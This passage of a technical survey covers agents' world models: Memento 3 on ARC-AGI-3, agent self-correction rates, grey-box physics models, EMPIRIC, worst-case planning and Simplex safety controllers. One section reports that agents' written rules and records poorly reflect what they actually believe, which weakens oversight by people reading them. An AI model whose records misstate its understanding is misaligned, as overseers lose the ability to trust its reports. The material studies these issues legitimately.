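An agent can also avoid the evidence that would show its model is wrong, like the robot that believed it could lift things only when a lamp was on. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried giving an agent two world models. The agent chose at random which model's plan to follow and tested both models against everything that happened. On the game that takes people the most actions, it needed 597 actions instead of 899. This was a single game, so it isn't clear how much of the difference was luck.

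### What Memento 3's results show

The agent with one world model completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games and received the maximum score of 100. It used 7,518 actions, 44% of the 17,135 that humans used. Claude Opus 5 scored 40.7 in the standard set-up of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark.

The rulebook seems to account for only a little of this difference. Memento 3 builds on the code of an earlier system, baseline1, which keeps a Python model and had already completed every level with a score of 99.0 and 8,347 actions. When Zhao and colleagues removed the rulebook from their agent in three games, it still completed every level, using 677 actions instead of 617. They acknowledge that strong language models have little room left to improve on the public games, and that completing these games doesn't show how much a particular design contributes.

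The games also suit exact replay because they are deterministic. If outcomes depended on chance, even a program with the right rules would eventually fail the test, and the agent might then invent rules to explain noise.

In the Atari game Pong, the program never reproduced every frame exactly, so Zhao and colleagues had to relax the test and judge it partly by how well it played. The agent first assumed that the ball could never bounce off a paddle horizontally, then saw it do so and replaced the rule. A later version corrected the vertical speeds. The final program won 21–0 in three games with different openings, without calling the language model during play.

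The agent learned this from 9,504 frames, while EfficientZero, a neural network method that also learns a world model, used 400,000. But the language model already had knowledge from its training, so the comparison is better evidence that prior knowledge reduces the experience an agent needs than that writing programs helps.

### How often agents correct their mistakes

An agent's success rate does not show how many wrong ideas it had along the way. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) compared records of people and language-model agents playing the same 25 ARC-AGI-3 games. The people thought aloud as they played, and the agents left written reasoning, notes and code. The researchers looked for false conclusions about a game's mechanisms that a player had accepted, leaving out tentative guesses, and then looked for evidence that the player later corrected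 them.

In 119 successful runs, the agents reached 593 wrong conclusions and corrected 451 of them, or 76%. In 144 successful human runs, players reached 15 wrong conclusions and corrected 11, or 73%. One player thought that a shape had to enter another before it could change length, then discovered that clicking its end was enough.

The similar percentages do not show that people and agents are equally good at correcting themselves. The agents' records contain about five wrong conclusions per run, while the human records contain one per ten runs. Liu and colleagues suggest that part of this difference arises because agents write down explicit claims that a researcher can check, while a person may form and drop a wrong idea without mentioning it.

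People also describe mechanisms more vaguely than agents do. Half of the human runs contained descriptions that left out details such as timing or distance, compared with 14% of the agent runs. One player said only that an enemy followed their path, while an agent recorded an enemy's route as five exact coordinates repeating every eight moves, a description that can be wrong in many more ways.

The human sample is also small, with only 15 errors. Even if those errors were independent, the true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Both samples include only successful runs, so they leave out errors that led to a loss.

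The researchers found no correction for 142 wrong conclusions the agents drew, more than one per successful run. The agents may have corrected some of these without recording it, but they evidently can finish a game while their notes contain false rules, so task success is weak evidence that a world model is correct.

Outside games, agents seem to correct a smaller share of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 records of agents using websites and desktop software. It identified 1,403 errors, and the agents resolved 725 of them (52%) without outside help. In one example, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar. It noticed the mistake at the next step and returned to the airline's website three steps later.

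Many of these errors are slips like this one rather than faults in a world model, so the rate isn't comparable with the one from ARC-AGI-3. The rate also varied between models, from 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 66% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the desktop tasks. On web tasks, agents using GPT-5 resolved 33% of errors.

Recoveries took a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although the slowest took 78. Agents that noticed an error usually did so within about one step, but the time they needed to fix it varied more. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the record contains no sign that the agent noticed the error, and the agent continued until the problem went away.

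Recovering from an error is also different from learning from it. Duan and colleagues found 200 pairs of errors in which an agent resolved one and later made another of the same type in the same task. A lasting revision should have prevented many of these repeats. The agents resolved 76% of the later errors in these pairs, compared with 47.5% when the two errors were of different types. They may have reused the earlier fix, or the errors that agents tend to repeat may be easier to fix.

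Leaving errors unresolved was associated with failure. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they resolved every error, but only 18% when they resolved some and 21% when they resolved none. Duan and colleagues therefore trained a program to predict, from the last few steps, which errors an agent would not resolve alone. The program identified 59% to 75% of these errors, depending on the language model. They did not test whether intervening at those moments would help.

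### Whether written rules show what an agent believes

Readable rules would make an agent easier to oversee if people could tell from them what it will predict and do. In WorldEvolver, the rules are only a weak guide to either. A rule appears in the world model's prompt, but whether the prediction follows it depends on the model's weights. WorldEvolver never shows the agent the rule, and shows it the prediction only if the confidence score is high enough. Gemma agents changed their draft action in only 5% to 17% of the steps where they received a prediction, though in many of the other steps the draft may have been fine already.

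A simple way to test whether rules matter is to remove them. With a larger model, Gemma-4-31B, WorldEvolver's word-for-word accuracy in ALFWorld was 56.4% with the rules and 56.3% without them. Individual predictions may have changed, and the stored outcomes may have supplied the same information as the rules. But a person who read only the rules would have learned little about why the predictions were right. The rules mattered more in ScienceWorld, where they raised the same model's accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0%.

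An agent can also act on knowledge that it never wrote down. WALL-E 2.0 keeps only rules that correct recorded mistakes, so its rules leave out whatever the language model already predicts correctly. Liu and colleagues also found a gap in the public records of GPT-6 Astra. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, Astra completed 12 of the 25 games, and its records showed that it had recognised 77.5% of the mechanisms it could have observed. With software that preserved more of its reasoning between steps, it completed all 25, but its records showed recognition of only 41.2%. Astra presumably understood more in the second case but wrote less of it in the public record, so someone relying on that record would have wrongly concluded that it understood less.

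Agents can also stop using correct rules. In the standard set-up, Astra abandoned 55 of the 221 mechanisms it had recognised. Agents using Schema, a system that builds executable models, abandoned 21 of 567. This suggests that code helps agents retain what they have learned, although the language models and the available records also differed.

Memento 3 comes closest to making the agent follow its written model. Its planner gets every prediction from the program, so it cannot ignore a rule the program implements. In Pong, the program also chooses every action. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, however, when the planner finds no route to the goal, the language model chooses what to explore, and the language model's weights influence that choice.

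Memento 3 also saves every version of the rulebook and the code, so people could review each revision. The rulebook is easier to read, but the planner uses the code, and only the language model that wrote both has judged that they match. Replay cannot reveal a mismatch in situations the agent has never encountered, but a reviewer could look for one by running the code on a new case, such as a box moving towards a wall in column 9. If the simulated box passes through that wall, the code does not follow the rule in the rulebook.

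## Grey-box models: combining known structure with learned parts

Memento 3 has to work out a game's rules from scratch. A robot's designers usually know a lot about its world in advance, such as how fast objects fall and that a jug keeps its shape when the gripper lifts it. A grey-box model has this knowledge built in and learns only the rest from data.

The term "grey-box" comes from system identification, and researchers disagree about the boundary between white-box and grey-box models. Gupta, Menda and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Structured Learning of Mechanical Systems*, call estimating the constants of known equations a white-box approach, while Mehta, Char and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Dynamical Systems*, call it grey-box. "Grey-box" seems the better label, because part of the model comes from data.

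### Four ways to combine knowledge with data

The simplest form is a set of known equations with unknown constants θ:

s′ = f(s, a; θ)

A program searches for the θ that minimises the squared differences between predicted and observed states. This assumes that the equations are right for some value of θ. Gupta and colleagues warn that the assumption often fails for contact, fluids, friction and worn joints.

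The second form adds a learned residual r, usually a neural network or another flexible function, to the known model:

s′ = f(s, a; θ) + r(s, a)

Singh, Lavda and colleagues (2026) give the example of an electrical circuit in *Variational Grey-Box Dynamics Matching*. In the known equation, the current I changes at the rate (V − U)/L, where V is the supply voltage, U the capacitor's voltage and L the inductance. The equation leaves out the resistance R, so the network has to learn the missing term, −(R/L) × I. This design assumes that the missing term depends only on the network's inputs. If the resistance rose with temperature and the network received no temperature reading, it could learn only an average effect across temperatures.

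In the third form, the equations stay fixed but a network h estimates their constants from recent observations:

s′ = f(s, a; θ̂), where θ̂ = h(recent history)

Mehta and colleagues use this approach for a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion reactor. The energy E in its plasma changes at the rate P − E/τ, where P is the heating power and τ measures how long the plasma holds its energy. Since τ varies, the network estimates it from the preceding measurements. The approach assumes that the equation always has the right form and only its constants change. They don't fully trust this assumption for the tokamak, so their model also includes a residual.

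The fourth form requires the learned parts to obey a known law. Gupta and colleagues use networks to learn a machine's energy instead of its motion. For joint positions q and velocities q̇, one network gives the mass matrix M(q), which describes how hard the joints are to accelerate, and another gives the potential energy V(q). Together they define the Lagrangian, which is kinetic minus potential energy:

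L = ½ q̇ᵀ M(q) q̇ − V(q)

The motion then follows from the Euler–Lagrange equation of classical mechanics,

d/dt (∂L/∂q̇) − ∂L/∂q = F,

where F stands for forces such as motors and friction. The software constructs M so that kinetic energy can never be negative, and an engineer who already has a formula for M, V or F can use it in place of the network. This form assumes only that the system is mechanical. But the law does not constrain everything. In the most general version, F is also an unrestricted network, so the model could still predict a joint that gains energy from nowhere.

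### A wrong repair to a braking model

Suppose a vehicle predicts its stopping distance with the formula

d = v² / (2μg),

where v is its speed, g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the friction between tyres and road, which is 0.7. The brakes take 0.12 seconds to engage, and the model leaves this out. At 10 m/s, the vehicle travels 1.2 metres in that time, so it stops after 8.5 metres instead of the predicted 7.3.

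If the agent can adjust only μ, it will lower μ to 0.60, which predicts 8.5 metres. This repair reproduces every recorded stop if they all started at 10 m/s. At 20 m/s, the repaired model predicts 34.0 metres when the true distance is 31.5, which makes the vehicle too cautious. At 5 m/s, it predicts 2.1 metres when the true distance is 2.4. If the vehicle started braking 2.2 metres from a wall, the model would predict a stop just short of the wall, but the vehicle would hit it at about 1.7 m/s.

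The errors have opposite signs because a delay adds distance in proportion to speed, while lower friction adds it in proportion to speed squared. The repaired model therefore underestimates the distance at every speed below 10 m/s. At 5 m/s it is still closer than the original model, which uses μ = 0.7 and predicts only 1.8 metres. But an agent that has just corrected its model and sees it match every stop has less reason to keep a safety margin.

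The other forms of grey-box model would handle the delay differently. A network that adjusted μ to the speed could match the stopping distances at 5, 10 and 20 m/s with values of 0.53, 0.60 and 0.65. But the road's friction is 0.7 at all three speeds, so anything else the agent calculated from μ, such as how fast it can take a bend, would be wrong. A residual could learn the missing 0.12 × v directly. In the fourth form, a network could learn the braking force at each moment after the command, and Newton's second law would turn the force into a distance. With recordings of the speed throughout each stop, the network could learn that the force is zero for the first 0.12 seconds.

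### Identifiability

An engineer who suspects a delay can add it to the equation as a second constant, t:

d = v² / (2μg) + v × t

The model is no longer misspecified, but data from stops at 10 m/s still cannot determine both constants. All of the following pairs of constants fit these data equally well.

| Friction μ | Delay t | Distance at 5 m/s | Distance at 10 m/s | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
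| 0.60 | 0.00 s | 2.1 m | 8.5 m | 34.0 m |
| 0.65 | 0.06 s | 2.3 m | 8.5 m | 32.6 m |
| 0.70 | 0.12 s | 2.4 m | 8.5 m | 31.5 m |
| 0.80 | 0.21 s | 2.6 m | 8.5 m | 29.7 m |

A thousand more stops at 10 m/s would make the 8.5 metres more precise without favouring any row. One stop at a different speed would separate them. Dividing the equation by v shows why:

d/v = v / (2μg) + t

This is a straight line in v. Its slope depends only on the friction, and its value at v = 0 is the delay. Stops from 10 and 20 m/s give 0.848 and 1.576 seconds for d/v. The line through these points gives μ = 0.70 and a delay of 0.12 seconds.

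When measurements are noisy, a wider gap between the speeds also gives a better estimate of the delay. If each measured distance has a standard error of 0.1 metres, one stop at 9 m/s and one at 11 m/s give the delay only to within about 0.07 seconds, which is more than half its true value. Stops at 5 and 20 m/s reduce the error to about 0.03 seconds. As with the weak gripper and the heavy object, the choice of test matters more than the number of repetitions.

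### When a flexible residual competes with the physics

Adding the delay requires someone to think of it. Statisticians have a more general remedy for models with unknown flaws. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, treat an observation as the sum of three parts:

y = f(x; θ) + δ(x) + measurement error

δ is the model discrepancy, the gap between the model and the world even with the best constants. The usual choice for δ is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves that a program can update with data. Kennedy and O'Hagan tried the method on measurements from a radiation release at Tomsk, using their model of how the radioactive material would spread. According to the lecture slides *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015), δ was also supposed to prevent overfitting of θ.

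Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied how well this works in a simple example where they knew the truth. In a version from the lecture *Uncertainty quantification*, the model predicts θx, while the true output is θx/(1 + x/20), with θ = 0.65. The true curve bends slightly below the model's straight line. Without a discrepancy term, fitting the model to the true outputs at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives θ = 0.56 instead of 0.65. More measurements at these points would only make the agent more certain of the wrong value. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan found such estimates to be biased and overconfident.

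Adding a Gaussian process made the predictions correct within the range of the data, but it recovered the true constant only when combined with a realistic prior on the discrepancy. The paper argues on theoretical grounds that the same holds for physical models in general.

In the braking example, any value of the friction coefficient μ can be paired with a residual that makes the predicted stopping distance exactly right. At 10 m/s, a friction of 0.7 with a residual of 1.2 metres fits as well as 0.9 with 2.8 metres, and even perfect measurements at every speed would not show which is correct. An engineer can identify the friction if they know that the missing part must be proportional to speed, as it is for any constant delay, but that knowledge can't come from the stopping distances.

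A correct constant does not guarantee good predictions outside the data either. The predictions of a Gaussian process with an average of zero, the kind *Inverting Imperfect Model* describes, return to zero far from any measurement. Suppose the agent has the right friction and has learned the residual from stops between 5 and 20 m/s. At a high enough speed, the learned correction returns to zero and the agent relies on the known formula alone. If this has happened by 30 m/s, the agent predicts that it will stop in 65.5 metres but actually needs 69.1.

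Neural networks have the same problem in a worse form because they are so flexible. If a network can represent the whole behaviour of the vehicle, it can cancel the known equation and replace it, and training will not prevent this, because training rewards only accurate predictions. The model would then be a black box with a physical formula attached. The usual remedy is a penalty on the size of the residual:

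loss = Σ (observed − f − r)² + λ Σ r²

When λ is large, the network contributes only where the known model fails badly. Mehta and colleagues mention a follow-up to their work that adjusts the weight between the two goals during training so that predictions rely on the physical model as much as possible.

However, a fit that uses the physics as much as possible may not find its true constants. For stops at 5, 10 and 20 m/s, the friction coefficient μ that minimizes the squared residuals is 0.64, not the true 0.70, because lower friction can account for a small part of the delay's effect. A penalty on the residual keeps it from replacing the formula, but also pushes μ towards the value that best hides the model's flaws.

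Designers can instead use more specific knowledge. Singh and colleagues penalise constants that move away from the values physicists expect, which would help here if someone had measured the friction of similar roads. Schoch and Ryll (2026), in *Optimal Control with Learned Critics under Unmodeled State Dependencies*, multiply the residual for each state variable by 0 or 1. A variable with a 0 follows the known equation exactly, which suits relations that hold by definition, such as velocity being the rate of change of position.

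Even a well-restricted residual can be hard to interpret. According to the *Discussion* accompanying mogp-emulator, a statistical software package, a discrepancy term has no true value because it is a simple stand-in for a very complicated difference. An engineer who sees a large residual at 20 m/s knows that the braking model fails at that speed, but not whether the cause is a delay, a wet road or worn brakes.

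### Does known structure save data?

Gupta and colleagues explain the case for grey-box models in terms of two kinds of error. A model with rigid equations has high bias, because it cannot represent some effects at all. A large neural network has high variance, because many settings of its weights fit the same limited data but make different predictions elsewhere. Correct structure rules out many of those settings without excluding the ones that match the real system.

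The experiments mostly support this. On a simulated double pendulum with motors, Gupta and colleagues' energy-based model needed less data than a plain neural network and controlled the pendulum better. Mehta and colleagues tested their models on simulated projectiles, a chaotic weather-like system and real measurements from a tokamak. They report that the models were more accurate, with fewer samples, than both several neural networks without the equations and standard methods that fitted the equations without a network. Singh and colleagues report that their method did as well as or better than purely data-driven models on physical simulations and weather forecasts.

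The results on real data are more convincing than those from simulation. Experimenters write a simulation's true equations themselves, so they can give the model a part of them that is exactly right. They have no such guarantee for a physicist's simplified equation for a plasma.

Structure also doesn't remove the need to collect data in the right places. Aoki, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Residual Dynamics for Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, simulated an off-road vehicle that knows the basic equations of motion and learns how slopes and soil affect its sideways movement and turning. For every route it considers, the software calculates how much an observation early on, at point p, would reduce the uncertainty at a later point q:

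reduction in variance at q = cov(p, q)² / (var(p) + noise variance)

This number doesn't depend on what the vehicle will observe at p, so the software can calculate it before the vehicle gets there. The software then favours routes that are both promising for the task and informative about their own later stretches. This raised the share of successful trips by 19.3 and 27.4 percentage points, at two rates of model updating, compared with learning only from whatever the vehicle happened to encounter. Both training methods used the same grey-box model, so the results don't show how it compares with black-box models.

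### How EMPIRIC writes missing physics as code

All these residuals are numerical functions that people cannot easily read. *EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot agent whose residual is a Python program. The agent starts with a physics engine, which is software that simulates how solid objects move and collide. Claude Opus 5 writes code for whatever the engine leaves out. The code can add forces, attach objects to each other or track quantities such as water temperature. "Residual" here includes any such extension, as well as a number added to a prediction.

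Suppose the robot has to build a bridge from blocks and glue, and the physics engine has no model of glue. Two glued blocks separate in one lift and hold together in the next, although they looked the same both times. No setting of mass or friction explains this, so the agent adds a program with a hidden variable that counts how long the blocks have been touching. The program joins the blocks once the count passes a curing time.

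The agent does not know the curing time, so it estimates it together with the program's other constants θ. It replays its recorded actions in the extended simulator and adds up the squared differences between the replay and the observations, each divided by its expected size. From this total error E(θ), it forms a belief:

p(θ | data) ∝ p₀(θ) × exp(−E(θ) / 2λ)

This is Bayesian updating with one change, the number λ. If the best replay fits the data as well as the expected errors allow, λ is 1. If it fits worse, λ rises and the belief widens, so a program with missing physics does not produce very confident estimates.

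The software also guards against the kind of mistake in the braking example, where the fitted value of a constant compensates for a missing mechanism. If no setting of the constants reproduces a recording even roughly, the software leaves that recording out of the fit and reports it to the agent as a sign that something is missing from the model. This check catches only obvious failures. For example, a single stop recorded only as a distance would pass, because adjusting the friction can reproduce any single distance.

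Before acting, the agent simulates each candidate plan 16 times, each time with constants and object positions drawn from its belief. The share of successful simulations is its estimate of the plan's chance of success. With 16 simulations, the standard error of this estimate is at most 12.5 percentage points. The language model judges whether a plan is good enough, without a fixed threshold. The agent can also run an experiment first, and it ranks experiments by how much their results should reduce its uncertainty about the constants.

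The agent attaches expected outcomes to each skill in the plan, such as "block A is attached to block B". After each skill runs, the software checks its expected outcomes against 16 new draws from the updated belief, and counts an expectation as unmet if it holds in fewer than half of them. An unmet expectation stops the plan by default. The agent can then change the plan, collect more data, estimate the constants again or rewrite the program.

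### What the experiments found

Liang and colleagues tested EMPIRIC in five simulated settings with noisy observations.

| Setting | Task | What the agent has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | Topple a target through a chain of dominoes | Friction |
| Bridge | Glue blocks into a bridge | How glue bonds |
| Balloons | Release balloons so that a box floats at a set height | Lift, and how balloons burst at the ceiling |
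| Boil | Fill jugs and heat them without spilling | Filling and heating |
| Fan | Blow a ball to a target | Airflow and drag |

Each run consisted of one or two training tasks and a harder test task, such as a chain of dominoes that turns a corner. A run counted as solved only if the agent completed every task. The agents had five runs in each setting.

EMPIRIC solved all 25 runs. An agent without a simulator solved 16, as did one that wrote its own. A third, which received the physics engine and the scene but no further help with modelling, solved 14. All four used the same language model and robot skills. EMPIRIC's lead over each of the other three is too large to be plausibly due to chance (p ≤ 0.002 for each).

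In the fan task, some of the other agents made an error much like the one in the braking example. They planned to slow the ball with an opposing fan but underestimated how long the robot would take to switch it on, and the ball rolled off the platform. In one run, EMPIRIC measured this delay.

EMPIRIC also solved as many runs as a reference agent that was given the true physics, 25 each. Because it had to learn the physics, it took between 12% and 18% more steps than the reference agent in three settings and 74% more in Boil, but it took 8% fewer in Fan. In the bridge task, its model mispredicted the position of the lifted beam, so the agent used the model only to check individual placements and measured the beam's tilt before the final release.

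The experimenters also removed parts of EMPIRIC. It solved 20 runs without its tools for estimating constants and 21 without its explicit treatment of uncertainty. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with the other agents, because the same statistical test gives p-values of about 0.05 and 0.11. In Boil and Fan, both reduced versions solved every run, sometimes in fewer steps than the full system, because cautious plans worked well enough there.

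The largest differences were in Balloons, where one reduced version solved two of five runs and the other solved three. All five failures happened when a balloon burst on the ceiling. The robot cannot take back a balloon it has released, and the box can rise too far before it settles. In one failed run, the agent relied on a simulation that left only 15 millimetres of clearance, although its earlier predictions had been wrong by more than that. The full system rejected a plan with a similarly small margin because it accounted for its past errors. Liang and colleagues conclude that estimating constants and uncertainty matters most when actions are irreversible. This is plausible, but the agent that received only the engine and the scene also solved all five Balloons runs, and in slightly fewer steps.

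It is also unclear how much of EMPIRIC's advantage comes from starting with a ready-made simulator of the scene. The agent that wrote its own simulator could use the same physics engine, but it lacked both the ready-made simulator and EMPIRIC's tools for fitting and checking models. None of the agents used a neural network trained on the recorded data as its world model, so the experiment doesn't compare grey-box with black-box models.

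### Two dominoes and a fan

Liang and colleagues also report one run on a physical robot arm. The robot had a fan and two dominoes, a green one of wood and a lighter grey one of hollow plastic. It did not know the dominoes' masses or the strength of the wind. Its first task was to blow the lighter domino into a target area. It placed each domino about 25 centimetres from the fan and switched the fan on for two seconds. The green domino stayed upright, while the grey one fell and slid into the target.

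The agent used these two gusts to write a program in which the wind is constant while the fan is on and then fades. For the test, the experimenters moved the target further away and asked the agent to get the heavier domino into it. The model predicted that the wind could not push the green domino that far, so the agent placed the grey one in front of the fan to fall against the green one. The green domino slid 9.9 centimetres and landed in the target. The model had predicted 10.1 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 2.3.

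The agent made this prediction without knowing the masses well. Its estimate for the grey domino was 160 grams, with a standard deviation of 73 grams. Many combinations of mass, friction and wind fit what the robot saw, and they can lead to similar predictions, just as different pairs of friction and delay all gave 8.5 metres.

The green domino's mass is a clearer case of poor identifiability. A domino that does not move might be slightly too heavy for the wind or far too heavy, so the test gave a lower limit for its mass but no upper limit. The estimate of about 300 grams and the prediction for the cascade therefore both depend on the prior's maximum of 400 grams. If the domino had been much heavier than that, the model could not have represented its mass, and the plan might have failed.

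The robot also relied heavily on engineers, who supplied the shapes of the objects, the software that located them in camera images, and tested skills for gripping dominoes and pressing the fan's button. In the simulations, the agent was likewise given the scene's geometry and a list of object features. The 25 simulation runs covered only five settings. The approach is also slow, with a median run of 107 minutes, compared with 64 for the agent without a simulator.

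Liang and colleagues did not test whether the agent's stated uncertainty is accurate, for example whether plans given a 90% chance of success succeed nine times out of ten. There is reason to doubt that it is, because the agent represents uncertainty only about the constants in its current program and the positions of objects. All 16 simulations of a plan run the same code, so if the program lacks a mechanism that matters, the plan can succeed in every simulation and still fail when the agent carries it out.

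## Acting safely while the model is in doubt

After an alarm, an agent may need a long time to find the cause and correct its model. It still has to act in the meantime, and the model it would normally use to choose its actions is the one in doubt.

*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a self-driving car about to turn left across a crossing it can only partly see. The crossing is probably clear, but a pedestrian might step out. If a parked van blocks the view, the car has at least six options, and each can go wrong.

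| Response | In the left turn | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Wait before the turn | The car blocks the road |
| Slow down | Turn at walking pace | The car spends longer in the path of oncoming traffic |
| Gather information | Creep forward until the camera sees past the van | The front of the car enters the other lane |
| Take a reversible action | Move only as far as the car can back out | Another car closes the gap behind it |
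| Hand over | Ask a human driver to decide | The driver needs time to understand the situation |
| Plan for the worst case | Assume that someone is behind the van | The car may never turn |

Ma and colleagues recommend that an agent that is still uncertain about something critical look further, wait or use a backup before it does anything irreversible. EMPIRIC's balloon failures show the danger, because the robot could not take back a balloon it had released.

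Stopping is usually the safest option for a robot arm on a workbench, but Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that disabling the controller of a self-driving car in use would be unsafe. Ma and colleagues add that a humanoid robot with a heavy load may have to adjust its footing before it can wait, and that a car that keeps waiting can cause a deadlock or provoke less predictable behaviour. A stop button therefore helps only if the machine is safe in the state where it stops. Handing over to a person costs money, but Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Physical AI* that withholding help a robot needs can undermine safety.

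### What caution costs

Suppose a robot can take a risky action, which gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 20 if it fails, or a safe action, which always gains 3. If the risky action succeeds with probability p, its average value is

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20.

The robot's best estimate of p is 0.85, but its uncertainty set runs from 0.6 to 0.9.

| Probability of success | Value of the risky action | Value of the safe action |
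|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (bottom of the set) | −2 | 3 |
| 0.77 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.85 (best estimate) | 5.5 | 3 |
| 0.90 (top of the set) | 7 | 3 |

A worst-case planner evaluates each action at the least favourable point in the uncertainty set, so it takes the safe action where a robot that relies on its best estimate takes the risky one.

By being cautious, the robot loses 2.5 per decision if the true probability is 0.85 and gains 5 if it is 0.6. If these were the only two possibilities, caution would be better on average only if the chance that 0.6 is right were more than one in three. Worst-case planning leaves out such chances, which makes sense when the robot has no good basis for estimating them or could not recover from a loss.

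In a plan with several steps, the worst-case value of a state s is

V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) (r(s, a, s′) + V(s′)) ],

where r is the immediate gain and U(s, a) is the uncertainty set for action a in state s. The planner chooses the action that does best when the probabilities are as bad as the set allows.

This can be far too pessimistic, because the formula picks the worst probabilities separately for each state and action. If an agent on the windy line did not know which way the wind blew, it would plan as if it faced a headwind whichever way it moved, which no steady wind could produce. The pessimism also compounds over a plan. The chance of five successes in a row is 44% if each step succeeds with probability 0.85, but only 8% if that probability is 0.6.

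Caution can sustain itself, as the false rule about the lamp did, because a robot that always takes the safe action never narrows its uncertainty set. It needs trials in which failure does little damage, such as lifting a fragile object just above a cushion. Suppose it succeeds in 85% of these trials and sets the bottom of its range for the success rate two standard errors below that. It would need about 74 trials before the worst case of the risky action was better than the safe action. If each trial meant a loss of 1, the robot would recover the total loss after 30 decisions, so the trials make sense only for a choice it will face often.

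Monitors can use worst-case reasoning too. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, give the example of a plane approaching a runway with vehicles on it. The monitor estimates the risk that the plane and a vehicle will come too close. Its model has a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability, and the monitor reports the highest risk that these limits allow. If that risk exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and the plane can abort the landing. Skurka and colleagues prove that the monitor never reports a lower risk than one with the exact probabilities would, as long as the true probabilities lie within the limits.

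The designers must still know which transitions are possible. If a vehicle does something for which the model has no transition, the true system lies outside the set that the proof covers.

### Simplex and its switching rule

Worst-case planning still relies on the doubtful model, though more cautiously. Engineers can instead add a backup controller that doesn't need the model. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller, which may contain a learned model, normally runs the machine. The backup controller is simple enough for engineers to verify, and a decision module switches between the two. According to *S3A* (2012), engineers have used Simplex in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics.

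The decision module has to switch to the backup controller early enough for the backup to work. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it violates no safety limit, and recoverable if the backup controller can keep the machine safe from there on. A car travelling at 10 m/s towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because the backup cannot stop the car in time. A common rule is to switch before the machine reaches the edge of the recoverable states, with a margin for how much the state can change between checks.

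At its top speed of 10 m/s, the vehicle from the braking example needs 8.5 metres to stop when the backup controller brakes as hard as it can. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the vehicle can travel 1 metre between checks, so the module should switch to the backup controller once a wall ahead is less than 9.5 metres away. It can return control to the complex controller when the system is safe and stable again, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

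This guarantee holds whatever the complex controller does, even if its model is completely wrong. But it requires the machine to start in a recoverable state, and the decision module and backup controller to run correctly in every control cycle (*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, 2017). An operating system crash could disable both, so *S3A* describes a version that runs them on a separate chip. A second copy of the learned controller would be a poor backup because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes, copies share design faults.

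The backup's own model must also be right. If engineers had used the wrongly repaired braking model, which underestimates stopping distances at low speeds, the module could switch too late. The margin would not make up the difference, because the vehicle might use all of it between two checks.

Switching too early is safe, but it gives up the complex controller's better performance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that a good switching rule depends on how well engineers can identify the recoverable states. If they can identify only some in advance, the software can check others during operation. Some systems try to verify each proposed sequence of commands and use a stored safe one if verification doesn't finish in time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a related approach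 that needs no verified backup, because the system can always return to the last safe trajectory it calculated.

A safeguard can also adjust a learned controller's commands without taking over completely. The filter in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) changes each command as little as necessary to ensure that a safe route to a known set of safe states still exists afterward, even if the model is somewhat wrong. Near the wall, it might slow the vehicle slightly where Simplex would brake hard.

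### A known model for the limits, a learned one for performance

Simplex does not use the learned model while the backup is in control. The method in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011) uses a known and a learned model together at every step. It is a form of model predictive control, in which the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again from the new state.

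The known model is

x̄ₙ₊₁ = A x̄ₙ + B uₙ + dₙ, with dₙ in W,

where x̄ is the predicted state, u is the control input, and the matrices A and B contain the engineers' knowledge. The error d is whatever this knowledge leaves out. The engineers do not know its value, but they assume that it always lies in a bounded set W. In the learned model, a function O takes the place of the unknown error:

x̃ₙ₊₁ = A x̃ₙ + B uₙ + Oₙ(x̃ₙ, uₙ).

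This is a grey-box model with a learned residual, which the software updates as data arrive. The controller first rules out any plan that, under the known model, would break a limit for some sequence of errors in W. It then uses the learned model to choose the best of the remaining plans.

Suppose a controller must keep a room between 18 and 24°C, and the known model is wrong by at most 0.5 degrees per step. The controller corrects half of any deviation from its plan at each step. The temperature can then be 0.5 degrees off the plan after one step, 0.75 after two, 0.875 after three, and never more than 1 degree. The controller therefore keeps its planned temperatures inside the limits by these amounts, which eventually narrows the planned range to 19 to 23°C. The learned model might predict that the afternoon sun will warm the room, so the heater can stay off. If the prediction is wrong,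 the room will be less comfortable or the heating bill higher, but the temperature will stay within the limits.

Aswani and colleagues prove that the system never breaks its limits if the known model is linear, its error stays in W for every permitted state and input, the controller measures the whole state with at most bounded noise, and a plan that satisfies the tightened limits exists at the start. Every plan must also end in a state from which a fixed feedback rule can keep the system safe, much like Simplex's recoverable states. If the inputs vary enough for the software to learn the true dynamics, the controller's choices also converge to those of a controller that already knows them.

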